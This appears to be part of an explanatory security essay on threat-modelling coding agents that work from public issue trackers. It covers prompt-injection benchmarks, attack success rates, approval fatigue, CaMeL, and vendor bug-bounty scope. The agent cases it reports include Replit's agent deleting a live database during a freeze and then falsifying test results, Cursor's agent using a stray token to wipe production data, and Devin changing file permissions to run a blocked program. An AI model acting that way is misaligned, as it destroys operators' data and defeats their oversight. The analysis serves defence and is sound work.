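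Staged writes help less against floods that come from many runs. The limit on pull requests applies to each run separately, so a stranger who files 50 issues can still get 50 pull requests. The company would also need a limit on how many runs one person can start in a day, and a cap on total runs to cover people with several accounts.

The company could get some of these benefits without adopting GitHub's whole system. It could replace Symphony's query tool, which is optional, with one that can only comment on the current issue and move it to "Human Review", with the orchestrator supplying the issue's identifier. A hijacked agent could then no longer close other reports or send its own work to be merged. Agents that haven't been hijacked would also lose freedom that OpenAI found useful, such as being able to file follow-up issues.

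Neither arrangement reliably stops a plausible but malicious change, which can pass every rule that staged writes enforce. According to Blockchain News, changes to financial software such as added delays, altered transaction logic and compromised key handling could get past both automated and human review.

The attacker may not need prompt injection. Suppose a customer complains that a password-reset link stops working after the first click. The agent makes the links reusable, updates the test that expected them to expire, and describes both changes accurately. It has fixed the reported problem, and the tests pass. But anyone who finds an old link in a mailbox can now take over the account.

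## Can the model or a human reviewer count as a security boundary?

Neither a model's resistance to injection nor a reviewer's attention can be an enforced boundary, because an enforced boundary holds no matter what the model outputs. Both still stop some attacks, and they may be the only protection against a change like the reusable password-reset link. The operator therefore needs to know how often they fail and how many times an attacker can try.

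### The case for training and detectors

A model that resists prompt injection protects everything the agent can reach, including whatever the operator forgot to lock down. It does this without restricting what the agent can do, and developers' results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, they never succeeded. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

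Developers also put safeguards around the model, including detectors, separate programs (often models themselves) that look for attacks in what the agent reads or does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anthropic has tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines techniques known to work, which is a harder test than a fixed list of old attacks.

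Figures for coding agents are scarcer. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. But 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the same model operated a graphical interface, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of security in another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic also called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. These models are replaced quickly, and Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing their successors in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5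 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, so it offers no comparable rate for coding.

### The case for enforced boundaries

People who count only enforced boundaries can accept all of these results and still object that a low rate leaves the attacker a way in, and that a new kind of attack may do better than those tested. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

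Enforced limits can also help when there is no prompt injection. In August, Willison (2026) shared advice to restrict egress, monitor agents, and keep them away from home directories and credentials. A reader pointed out that the model in the attack under discussion had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", because the agent's environment had caused the harm. Better resistance to injected instructions would not have addressed it.

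Enforcement can also miss attacks. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex CLI, running without approvals, wrote package settings that would redirect later installations to an attacker's source. The sandbox allowed this because projects legitimately contain such files, and a rule about where an agent may write does not restrict what the file will do. An operator could block those particular files, but would have to identify them in advance.

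### What IssueTrojanBench measured

In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested a situation close to the example company's, in which a coding agent works on a malicious issue. They created 696 malicious variants of six ordinary issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests. The variants combined four kinds of harm with six places for the instructions, such as the issue's description, a comment or an attached PDF, and varied the wording and layout. They ran each variant on six pairings of agent and model, for 4,176 runs.

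According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the agent carried out the harmful action in 2,776 runs, which gives the paper's overall rate of 66.5%. Some headlines cite 79%, which is the rate for a single agent, Codex Desktop. Vaughan (2026) gives the breakdown in an article also titled *IssueTrojanBench*.

| Runs counted | Harmful action carried out |
|---|---|
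| All runs | 66.5% |
| Codex Desktop | 79.2% |
| Cursor | 66.5% |
| Claude Code | 41.1% |
| Any agent with GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% |
| Any agent with GPT-5.4 | 73.6% |
| Any agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1% |
| Installing the attacker's package | 96.6% |
| Weakening the agent's own configuration | 84.7% |
| Leaving a script to run later | 59.8% |
| Exhausting the machine's resources | 24.9% |

Secondary accounts disagree about which models ran in which agent. The rates match the total only if Codex Desktop ran with the two GPT models, Claude Code with Sonnet alone, and Cursor with all three. In that case, the agent made no visible difference. Sonnet had the same rate in Cursor as in Claude Code, and Cursor's average was lower than Codex Desktop's only because Cursor's average included Sonnet.

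The attack failed in 1,400 runs. In 1,160 of them the model refused outright, and in 240 it distrusted the source of the instructions. Singh and colleagues attribute the rejections "almost entirely" to the models, while Vaughan attributes none to the agent frameworks. The agents were running autonomously, though, so the result shows only that their limits, as deployed, permitted these actions, not that stricter limits would fail.

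Vaughan argues that Codex CLI, which the team did not test, has a sandbox that would contain all four kinds of harm. He may be right while the network is off. But his suggested allowlist includes PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The benchmark's malicious packages pose as ordinary PyPI packages, so a sandbox with that allowlist would let the agent install one.

The team also tried spotlighting, which labels outside text as data, and found that it offered little protection. The developers of OpenHands, another coding agent, had responded similarly to one of the vulnerabilities in the supply-chain study by adding a warning to the prompt that repository content is untrusted.

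The 4,176 runs cover a narrow sample, because all the variants come from six issues and the agents received one task prompt. Changing the language, capitalisation or position of the text didn't affect the outcome, so many runs were near-repeats. Promptfoo, which catalogues such research, cautions against treating the rates as a ranking of vendors or an estimate of real-world frequency. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

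Even so, the benchmark points to a problem that better resistance may not solve. When someone asks an agent to resolve an issue, any step described in the issue looks like part of the job. Developers install packages every day, which may be why the package installation attack nearly always worked, whereas exhausting the machine's resources is an odd way to fix a bug. A model trained to ignore instructions that intrude on its task has little to detect when the malicious instructions are in the task description itself.

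### How the user's request changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and varied the user's request. They put malicious code into copies of 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks. They also varied the style of the request and the extra guidance the agent received, for 1,920 runs in all. An attack counted as successful if a planted secret reached a test server.

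| Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The highest rate is about 5.3 times the lowest, although the paper's text gives 4.5 times. The malicious code was in a test file for every task except installation, where it was in a configuration file. The fairest comparison is therefore between running the tests and fixing a bug. An agent that runs the whole test suite will probably execute the malicious file, whereas one that fixes a bug may run only a few tests.

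The task also affected how the agent treated what it read. In a closer analysis of two tasks, the agent warned the user in 30.9% of installation runs but only 8.2% of test runs. The gap remained when the researchers counted only runs where the agent had opened the malicious file. In one project, the agent inspected a configuration file during installation and spotted the attack. When asked to run that project's tests, it treated the malicious test file as something to get working.

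Very brief requests lowered the attack success rate slightly, but not because the agent was more cautious. In one example, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before reaching the tests that contained the attack. Typing errors seemed to raise the rate a little, though the difference could be due to chance.

Adding security rules to the agent's guidance produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the agent gave the warning after the malicious code had run. Zhu and colleagues recommend that software block execution as soon as the agent raises an alert. The example company's agents mostly fix bugs, the safest of the four tasks, but a customer can switch them to the riskiest task by writing "please run the full test suite" in an issue.

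The ordering held across the agents and models the team compared, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant. All the attacks aimed to steal data, and the agents could act without approval. Earlier measurements are mostly of historical interest. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested 314 payloads on AI coding editors in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), but those products have since changed their models and defences.

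### What a success rate means after many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% over ten attempts and 70% over 120. A stranger who files four issues a day at the example company makes 120 attempts in a month. To keep the monthly risk at 1%, the company would need p to be about one in 12,000.

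Few published tests could establish a rate that low. If p were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty. Anthropic's 0% for coding is more informative if the 200 attempts were repeated across many scenarios, but it still covers only attacks like those tested. A published figure may also already include repetition. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is the rate after 15 attempts, so it is not p. If the formula held, eight such series, or 120 attempts, would produce at least one success about 15% of the time.

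The formula often overstates the risk, because attempts on the same target are not independent. For Opus 4.6, the first attempt at its graphical interface had a 17.8% chance of success, from which the formula predicts 86% after ten attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, presumably because almost no attack worked in some scenarios. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed against one set-up in a hundred and never against the other 99. The average success rate would be 1%, but attacking the same set-up 120 times would be no more likely to succeed than attacking it once. This would reassure an operator only if it knew that its set-up was one of the 99.

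Attackers can raise the risk by adapting. On a public project, they can read the agent's comments and pull requests to see how it reacted, then adjust the next attempt. They can also rehearse on a private copy of the same model and harness, so the first attempt the operator sees may follow many private ones. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of revision to build their TrojanBench test set, and they report an average success rate above 60% against targets that included commercial agents.

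A detector helps most when it fails on different attacks from the model. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed against the model and a detector misses 10% of attempts. If the two fail independently, p, the success rate per attempt, falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 120 attempts drops from 70% to 11%. If the detector is a similar model, the same wording may fool both, which would make the improvement smaller.

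False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. If attacks were as rare as the hidden ones that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand would raise some 3,300 false alarms for every real attack. A targeted company would see fewer false alarms per real attack, but a detector that blocks work, as GitHub's detection job does, would still delay some honest customers' reports. Tests of defences therefore have to measure lost usefulness as well as safety. *RepoGuardBench* measures both for eight lightweight defences on small open models that repair code.

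### What a human approver can see

People can approve an agent's work at several points, and each shows them something different.

| Decision | What the person sees | What may be out of sight | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning an issue | The issue as the tracker displays it | Hidden text, and comments that arrive later | Nothing |
| Allowing a command | The command | The script it runs or the package it downloads | Earlier commands in the run |
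| Starting a build | The changed files | Code that the build will download | The agent's whole run, including any leak |
| Merging a pull request | The changes and the agent's description | The code inside a new package | The run, and perhaps a build |

Software can guarantee that nothing merges until an employee clicks "approve", and that requirement is an enforced boundary if the agent can't bypass it. Because software can't guarantee that the employee understood the change, a threat model should record the approval requirement as a property to test and the reviewer's judgement as an assumption.

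Promptfoo recommends that an approval screen show the actual command, its destination, the files it affects and the source of the request. The source would be especially useful at the example company. An employee who sees only "install this package" has little basis for a decision, but might refuse after learning that the package name came from a stranger's comment. The harness can list the untrusted text that a run has read, but it cannot reliably identify which piece led to the command, because the model combines everything in its input.

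The number of approval requests matters as much as what they show. The longer run in Zhu's example involved 52 tool calls. If the example company handled 20 such issues a day and required approval for every call, an employee would have to review 1,040 requests a day. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly three hours, almost all of it spent on harmless commands. People in that position tend to approve out of habit or turn the prompts off, a problem known as approval fatigue.

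Some risk assessments rely heavily on a watchful user. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) rates Claude Code's risk as low to medium, partly because developers can see commands before they run, and Cursor's as medium to high, noting that users can configure automatic approval. The lower rating depends on a developer being present, so it does not apply to an orchestrator's agents.

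Reviewing the finished pull request takes fewer decisions, but each is harder. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) warn that agents introduce security risks in important files faster than human reviewers may be able to handle. This is evidence about workload and doesn't show how often a reviewer would catch a deliberate flaw. The attack benchmarks don't measure that either, because Zhu and colleagues leave human approval to future work and Singh and colleagues ran their agents autonomously.

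An operator could directly measure how well reviewers catch bad changes by planting harmless flaws in some of the agents' pull requests and counting how many the reviewers find. Even a reviewer who catches 90% of malicious changes would have a 65% chance of missing at least one out of ten, assuming the misses are independent.

Human attention is best saved for a few decisions with serious consequences. Promptfoo's list is a reasonable start: new dependencies, changes to security settings, anything that will run again later, and commands that use a lot of resources. Ordinary code can detect most of these and hold them until a person has reviewed them.

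### CaMeL and its cost for open-ended coding

Some designs aim to limit the harm even when injected text fools a model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It fixes the permitted actions before the system reads any untrusted data, and divides the work among three parts:

1. A planning model sees the trusted request and the available tools, but no untrusted text. It writes a short program to carry out the request.
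2. A second model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or a name, for the program to use.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks the operator's policy before every tool call.

Suppose the example company wants to label each bug report with the product version the customer uses. The planning model writes a program that fetches the issue, uses the second model to find the version number, checks the answer against a list of real versions, and adds the label. A stranger might write an issue that instructs the system to fetch a private file. That text reaches only the second model, which cannot fetch anything, and the program has no step that opens private files. At worst, the program adds the wrong label. This limit holds whatever the second model outputs, so the boundary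 is enforced.

Fixing a bug is harder to plan in advance because the agent has to read the issue to know which file to open, and read the file to know what to try next. A program written beforehand would need a step such as "edit files and run commands until the tests pass", and during that step a hijacked model could do as much as it could without the program. If the planning model revised the program after reading each result, it would be exposed to untrusted text.

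CaMeL also relies on a trusted request. In an issue-driven system, the stranger's issue contains the request, so the operator has to replace it with a general instruction, such as "fix the reported bug", and treat the issue as data. The patch would still come from a model that had read the stranger's text. The interpreter could restrict where the patch goes, but it could not check whether the code was safe.

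Zhu and colleagues mention CaMeL and FIDES, which constrain an agent's control flow, and PFI, which isolates the processing of untrusted content. They caution that checking every action exhaustively would slow agents down, so they propose a light check on routine edits and a stronger one on configuration and test files before anything runs.

The example company could use a fixed plan for everything except the coding. Ordinary code would choose the issue, prepare the workspace, collect the patch, open one pull request and post one comment. The agent could work freely in the workspace, which would contain no private code or credentials. As with staged writes, a bad patch could get through, so the company would still need tests that the agent cannot change and a reviewer with enough time to read the code.

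## What should be in scope, and what may be left out?

A company that keeps secrets out of its workspaces and reviews every patch has addressed only some threats, and its threat model should record which others it left out on purpose. "Scope" can mean either the threats a system must withstand (design scope) or the reports a developer accepts as vulnerabilities (reporting scope). These reports often come through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Developers use reporting scope to decide what to investigate and pay for, so a risk outside it may still belong in the design scope of everyone who uses the product.

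### Risks that the vendor declines and the operator inherits

Codex runs its model's commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes how malicious code in a repository could escape that sandbox and run with the user's own permissions. The researchers, who work with the security company TrendAI, reported the flaw in February. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but rejected the report on 13 April as outside the scope of its bug bounty. The researchers replied that they wanted no reward and asked when the flaw would be fixed. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The researchers published it two weeks later, and their only advice to users was to restrict their use of Codex.

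OpenAI's answer may be a fair way to allocate bounty money, since a flaw outside the default product presumably affects fewer people. But an operator who uses the affected component is still exposed. According to the advisory, the flaw is in Codex's JavaScript execution environment, so each operator has to find out whether its set-up includes that environment.

In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic holds users responsible for a different risk, which arises when they let Claude Code accept its own file edits automatically. Anthropic notes that in this mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working directory, and that other software may then execute those files. An unattended agent needs a mode like this because nobody is there to approve each edit. The example company's threat model therefore needs an entry for every program that reacts to files the agent writes, as the editor did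 in RoguePilot.

Developers sometimes explicitly leave the operator to decide whether a threat is in scope. Codex can restrict network traffic to listed domains, and it checks that a permitted name does not lead to a private address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this check as best-effort and advises further controls at a lower level "if hostile DNS is in scope". Operators have to decide whether an attacker might control DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, before they can tell whether Codex's check is enough.

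### What Anthropic and OpenAI accept as vulnerabilities

| Product | Injection by itself | Injection that crosses a permission boundary | Actions after the user has trusted a project or a mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The bounty rules do not name it, and they exclude problems with the model's responses | Anthropic accepts reports of commands that run without the required approval | The user answers for automatically accepted edits |
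| Claude Code GitHub Action | Anthropic warns that outsiders may get past its filters | Anthropic rated Jha's report High | The maintainer answers for the workflow's settings |
| Codex | OpenAI accepts it if the attack works at least half the time and does harm | Reports go to a separate security bounty | OpenAI closed one report as a risk the user had accepted |

Anthropic's bug bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report to a separate address. A report showing only that Claude followed instructions in untrusted text could be in or out of scope.

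Scope is clearer when an injection gets past a restriction. Microsoft found that Claude Code removed credentials from the environment it gave to its shell but did not restrict its file-reading tool in the same way, so a hijacked agent could use that tool to read the workflow's API key. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128. The same injection might still hijack the agent, but it would no longer reach the key by that route. Jha stresses that the flaw in Anthropic's action "isn't ordinary prompt injection", because the comment reached a privileged run after the cutoff that should have kept it out.

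In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty for harms that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The program accepts third-party prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's data or do something harmful, if the result is reproducible at least 50% of the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Codex among the products covered and a maximum reward of $7,500.

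The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating results they cannot repeat, but an attacker needs only one success. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify. By the formula in the previous section, it would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. A stranger filing four issues a day could make that many attempts in under a week.

Users may not understand what they are agreeing to when they trust a project. PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* examines the question Codex asks when someone first opens a project. Codex warns of prompt injection but does not mention that agreeing also loads the project's settings, which can start programs outside the sandbox. In normal use, the only alternative to agreeing is to quit. The trust also persists, so if a harmless project later adds a malicious setting, Codex loads it without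 asking again.

PromptArmor, a security vendor, reported this in February 2026. OpenAI closed the report two days later, replying "End-user already accepting the risk. This is working intended." That reply would be stronger if the question put to the user named the risk. Administrators can limit which tool servers Codex may start, and an operator who lets agents open other people's projects should do so. By contrast, Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes code that ran before the user had clicked "trust", so no vendor could attribute it to the user's decision.

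### Three answers to Comment and Control

Guan's Comment and Control attacks put a similar problem to three developers, who classified it and paid for it differently.

| Developer | Classification | Payment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one program and added advice to its documentation |
| Google | Accepted as a vulnerability | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
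| GitHub | A known issue at first, then an "architectural limitation" | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

Bounty payments do not match severity ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 in the same month it paid the $100 bounty. Anthropic's May 2026 rules award $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change. That may explain the amount, but the rules came six months after the payment, and Anthropic had also changed its code.

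GitHub first closed the Copilot report as "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and said it could not reproduce the result. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code, according to ThreatCluster's copy of his report. GitHub had written a filter specifically to keep these credentials from the agent's commands, so it had set a boundary, and that boundary failed. GitHub reopened the report, called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation", and paid for what it described as a thoughtful submission.

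An operator should keep a threat in scope even if an architectural limitation means a fix will take time. Until GitHub changes the runtime, an operator should assume that a hijacked agent can read credentials held by neighbouring processes. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that GitHub's March 2026 roadmap for Actions included more narrowly scoped secrets and an egress firewall. Narrower secrets would reduce what an attacker could steal. The firewall would help less, because this attack sent the credentials out through GitHub itself.

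Guan told SecurityWeek, for *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google had added instructions to the prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. That response changed the likelihood of an attack, but not what a successful one could do. Google went further after Novee's report on Gemini CLI, and GitHub patched RoguePilot, so both companies have acted on injections that reached credentials, whatever they called the problem.

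None of the three companies published an advisory for Comment and Control or assigned a CVE, a public identifier that lets security scanners recognise a known flaw. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Guan as saying that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never find out. The Next Web acknowledges that no established framework exists for disclosing flaws of this kind, but argues that a stolen token does the same damage however the thief obtained it. Anthropic did issue an advisory for the Claude Code flaw involving Hugging Face download counts, so an injection flaw can receive one. That flaw was in a specific tool that could be repaired, and there was a version number to give users.

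### Should injection by itself count as a vulnerability?

A developer has good reasons to leave prompt injection itself out of scope. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so if every wording counted, researchers could file reports without end and each patch would block only one wording. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and all injections arguably share one. Engineers can, however, repair the boundary that limits what the model can do, and test the repair. Microsoft's report led to a change that protects the key from any current or future injection that uses the same route.

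This reasoning depends on users knowing which boundary is supposed to protect them, and often they can't tell. Anthropic alone has published three GitHub actions and makes different promises about each. It tells users of Claude Code Security Review to run it only on trusted pull requests. For its general action, Anthropic describes filters that strip hidden text, warns that attackers may find ways around them, and recommends reading outsiders' raw text first. In draft documentation for its base action, Anthropic states that the action enforces no trust boundaries and that the caller must ensure the inputs are trusted. A maintainer who confuses these similar actions may have none of the protection they expected.

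Sometimes the terms are hard to find. OpenAI's *Security Policy* (2026), a short document in the Codex repository, refers researchers to the bounty platform Bugcrowd for the rules. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, found that OpenAI's bounty rules described the sandbox of an earlier product, Code Interpreter, more usefully than the official documentation did. Users should not have to read bounty rules to learn a sandbox's limits.

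Even a careful reader can rely on a broken boundary. *Coding Agent Security*, a survey by kenhuangus sponsored by the security firm Reva AI, describes a Claude Code flaw in which a setting meant to block all outbound traffic allowed all of it. The CVE listed a software library instead of Claude Code, so a user searching for the product would have missed it. According to the survey, Anthropic fixed this flaw and another in the same network sandbox without an advisory.

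Better documentation answers part of this objection. Anthropic now explains that Claude Code's working-directory limit is a permission prompt in manual mode, so a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user can. It points users who want a limit enforced by the operating system to the sandbox, so operators can tell which of the two is an enforced boundary. A developer who lists the enforced boundaries, fixes any flaw that lets an agent cross them and announces the fixes can reasonably decline to pay for reports of injection alone. An operator whose agents read strangers' issues cannot leave injection out of scope, because each listed boundary exists for the case in which an injection succeeds.

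### A test for exclusions

An operator can rely on an exclusion if it passes four checks:

1. Someone has written it down.
2. A named person owns it and will revisit it when the system changes.
3. Code or settings enforce the condition that justifies it.
4. Somebody would notice a breach.

Anthropic's advice to use Claude Code Security Review only on trusted pull requests passes the first check. The maintainer who installs the workflow is responsible for the exclusion, perhaps without having read it. The advice doesn't stop the workflow from starting on a stranger's pull request, so Anthropic also recommends a GitHub setting that holds outside contributions until a maintainer approves them. Without that setting, the third check fails. The fourth is also doubtful, because Lyons reports that an attacker could afterwards change the title back to an innocent one, close the pull request and delete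 the comment containing the credentials.

Anthropic's bounty excludes compromises by insiders, dependency hijacking and denial of service (attacks that make a service unavailable). These limits are sensible for a program that pays outsiders to attack Anthropic's systems, but the example company would need its own reasons to adopt them in its threat model. The table adds a compromised model provider, another threat that operators often leave out.

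| Threat | Condition that would justify the exclusion | What could enforce it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious maintainer | The agent gives maintainers no power they lack already | A separate token for each repository | The hosting service's audit log |
| Compromised dependency | Agents install only versions that an employee has approved | A private package store as the only permitted source | Blocked downloads, and alerts about versions already in the store |
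| Compromised model provider | The provider receives nothing secret, and its output can do no lasting harm | Limits on the agent's data and permissions | Perhaps not at all |
| Denial of service | No stranger can use more than a fixed share of money or capacity | Caps on spending and on runs | An alert when usage nears a cap |

The company can leave out maintainers who misuse access it meant to give them, because they could do the same harm without an agent. This exclusion covers only the company's own maintainers, not those of other projects that the agents read. It also fails while the agents use a shared token. A contractor who can change only the public repository could add a line to that repository's instruction file and have an agent fetch private code that the contractor couldn't otherwise reach. The company has to split the token before the exclusion holds.

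Compromised dependencies have to stay in scope because the company's agents download whatever packages they choose. The agent software is also a dependency. In June 2026, according to kenhuangus, attackers used one stolen developer account to republish more than 140 packages of Mastra, a framework for building agents, with a malicious addition. A year earlier, someone got destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, which had about 964,000 installations. Amazon said the commands were too malformed to run, though some researchers disputed this. With a private package store, the company could exclude only approved versions that later turn out to be malicious, and make an employee responsible for following security notices.

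The usual reason for leaving out a compromised model provider, "we trust the provider", fails the third check because the company cannot enforce the provider's honesty. The design already covers most of the damage because it treats all model output as attacker-controlled, so a hostile provider could do little through one agent that a hijacked agent could not. However, the provider could misdirect every run at once, along with any reviewer or detector that uses the same model. It also receives all the text that the harness sends. For private repositories, the company has to either accept that exposure as a business risk and record who accepted it, or use a model that it runs itself.

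Denial of service is the easiest of the four to exclude, if the company sets the caps first. The company could then accept that a determined stranger may use up the day's allowance for public issues. Agents working on private repositories would need a separate allowance, or the stranger could stop their work too.

### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

All of these threats involve someone who means harm, but an agent can also take destructive action that nobody asked for. kenhuangus describes two cases. In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, then produced false test results and claimed that the data could not be restored. In April 2026, an agent in the editor Cursor hit a credential error while working for PocketOS, a software company. It searched the code, found an unrelated access token and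 used it to delete the company's production database and its backups in a single request. These accounts come largely from the affected founders, and the survey's sponsor sells controls on what agents may do, but neither account relies on a subtle interpretation of what went wrong.

One agent's mistake could also spread to others, even without an attacker. If an agent can leave files or messages where another agent will read them, the second may build on the first one's bad decision. Operators should therefore test whether runs they meant to keep separate can reach each other.

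Bounty programs also differ on whether they cover harm that no attacker caused, although a lost database harms the operator equally either way. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material, and does not require that an attacker caused them. Anthropic's security bounty excludes issues with the model's responses, so a report of an agent making a bad decision on its own might not qualify.

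Many of the controls designed for hijacking help, but some of them depend on there being hostile text to find.

| Control | Against a hijacked agent | Against an agent that exceeds its authority unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on authors | Keeps some hostile text out of the prompt | Has no effect, because no hostile text is involved |
| Injection detector | Catches some attacks | Has no injected instruction to recognise |
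| Strict limits only on runs from public issues | Cover the most exposed runs | Miss runs that employees start |
| No production credentials within reach | Prevents their theft | Would have stopped the PocketOS deletion |
| Staged writes | Reject kinds of change the operator has not allowed | Do the same, if the agent has no direct route |
| Backups that the agent cannot delete | Allow recovery from sabotage | Allow recovery from a mistake |

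A token's permissions are the same whatever the reason for a request, so enforced boundaries cover both cases if they apply to every run. The example company might set looser limits for its private repositories because only employees can file issues there. That would be reasonable against injection, apart from the risk from packages, but it would give the least restricted agents access to the most valuable data.

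The agent must also be unable to remove the boundary. kenhuangus reports that when the researcher Johann Rehberger tested the coding agent Devin with a hostile issue in April 2025, file permissions stopped a downloaded program from running until Devin changed the permissions and ran it. An agent trying to finish a legitimate task could remove an obstacle in the same way. Replit's freeze was even weaker because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive later promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

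Such separation doesn't help when the harmful action is part of the job. An agent allowed to tidy up old issues may close the wrong ones, and one allowed to change a database's structure may delete a column that customers need. For those tasks, the company needs a way to undo changes and a limit on how much one run can alter before a person reviews it.

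## What changes when the system is built for a single tenant?

Symphony and its unofficial fork leave isolation between tenants out of scope because they assume a single tenant, meaning that one operator runs one instance of the system with one set of credentials, and no users need protection from each other. The example company meets these conditions as long as its agents work only for its own staff and every employee may read all three repositories. But a set of credentials can include several tokens, so the company could issue a separate token for each repository and still have a single tenant. The assumption therefore doesn't justify sharing one token among its agents.

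### What the assumption removes

A service with many customers has to keep each customer's code, credentials and logs away from agents working for the others. A company that runs agents only for itself can skip that work. It can also skip per-user authorisation, the check on every request that the user may see the requested item, because everyone who uses the system may see everything in it.

The company also doesn't need a login on a dashboard that accepts connections only from the same machine. The fork's dashboard works this way by default, which is why *docs/SECURITY.md* excludes both a login and encryption of the local connection. That justification no longer holds if an operator opens the dashboard to the network.

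However, the agent may run on that machine too. If it shares the machine's network, a hijacked agent can open the dashboard, which has no login, and read whatever it displays about work on other issues. Running the agent in a container with its own network prevents this.

### An attacker does not have to be a tenant

Many people can influence an agent even when its system has only one tenant. For example, a customer who files a bug report on a public tracker is not a tenant, because the company's system holds none of that customer's data to protect, but the text of the report still reaches the agent's prompt. An operator can count tenants to work out whose data to keep apart, but also has to identify who can influence the agent.

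The fork's notes exclude isolation between tenants but list malicious issue content as the first threat. They name three kinds of such content: text that the operating system would run as a command, identifiers that lead outside the workspace directory, and prompt injection.

The notes then list the boundaries the fork enforces, which deal with the first two kinds. The orchestrator rejects any identifier with an unexpected character, whereas Symphony replaces the character. The orchestrator also passes an issue's title and labels to its set-up scripts as environment variables, so the text never becomes part of a command, and it sends the tracker parameterised queries. None of these boundaries limits what a hijacked agent may do with its tools, so an operator who adopts the fork has to supply those limits.

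The set-up scripts are a further risk because they inherit the orchestrator's environment variables, which include the key to the tracker. If a script installs packages, code in any of them could read the key. Having a single tenant doesn't remove this risk, because package authors, like the customer, are not tenants.

### OpenClaw's levels of trust

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people talk to through messaging apps such as Telegram. It can run commands and write code on its user's computer. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, analysed its design as it stood in February 2026. Although OpenClaw acts for one person, its developers did not give everyone who can reach it the same trust:

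| Where a message comes from | How OpenClaw limits it |
|---|---|
| A direct message | The sender has to be paired with the assistant, and each conversation is separate |
| A group chat | Only listed members can use the assistant, and public sessions run in a sandbox |
| The main session | No sandbox by default, and usually all the permissions of the computer's user |

An issue-driven agent needs similar distinctions, but the first step, deciding who may talk to the agent, is harder with a public tracker. OpenClaw's user can limit access to chosen people, but the example company wants reports from customers it doesn't know.

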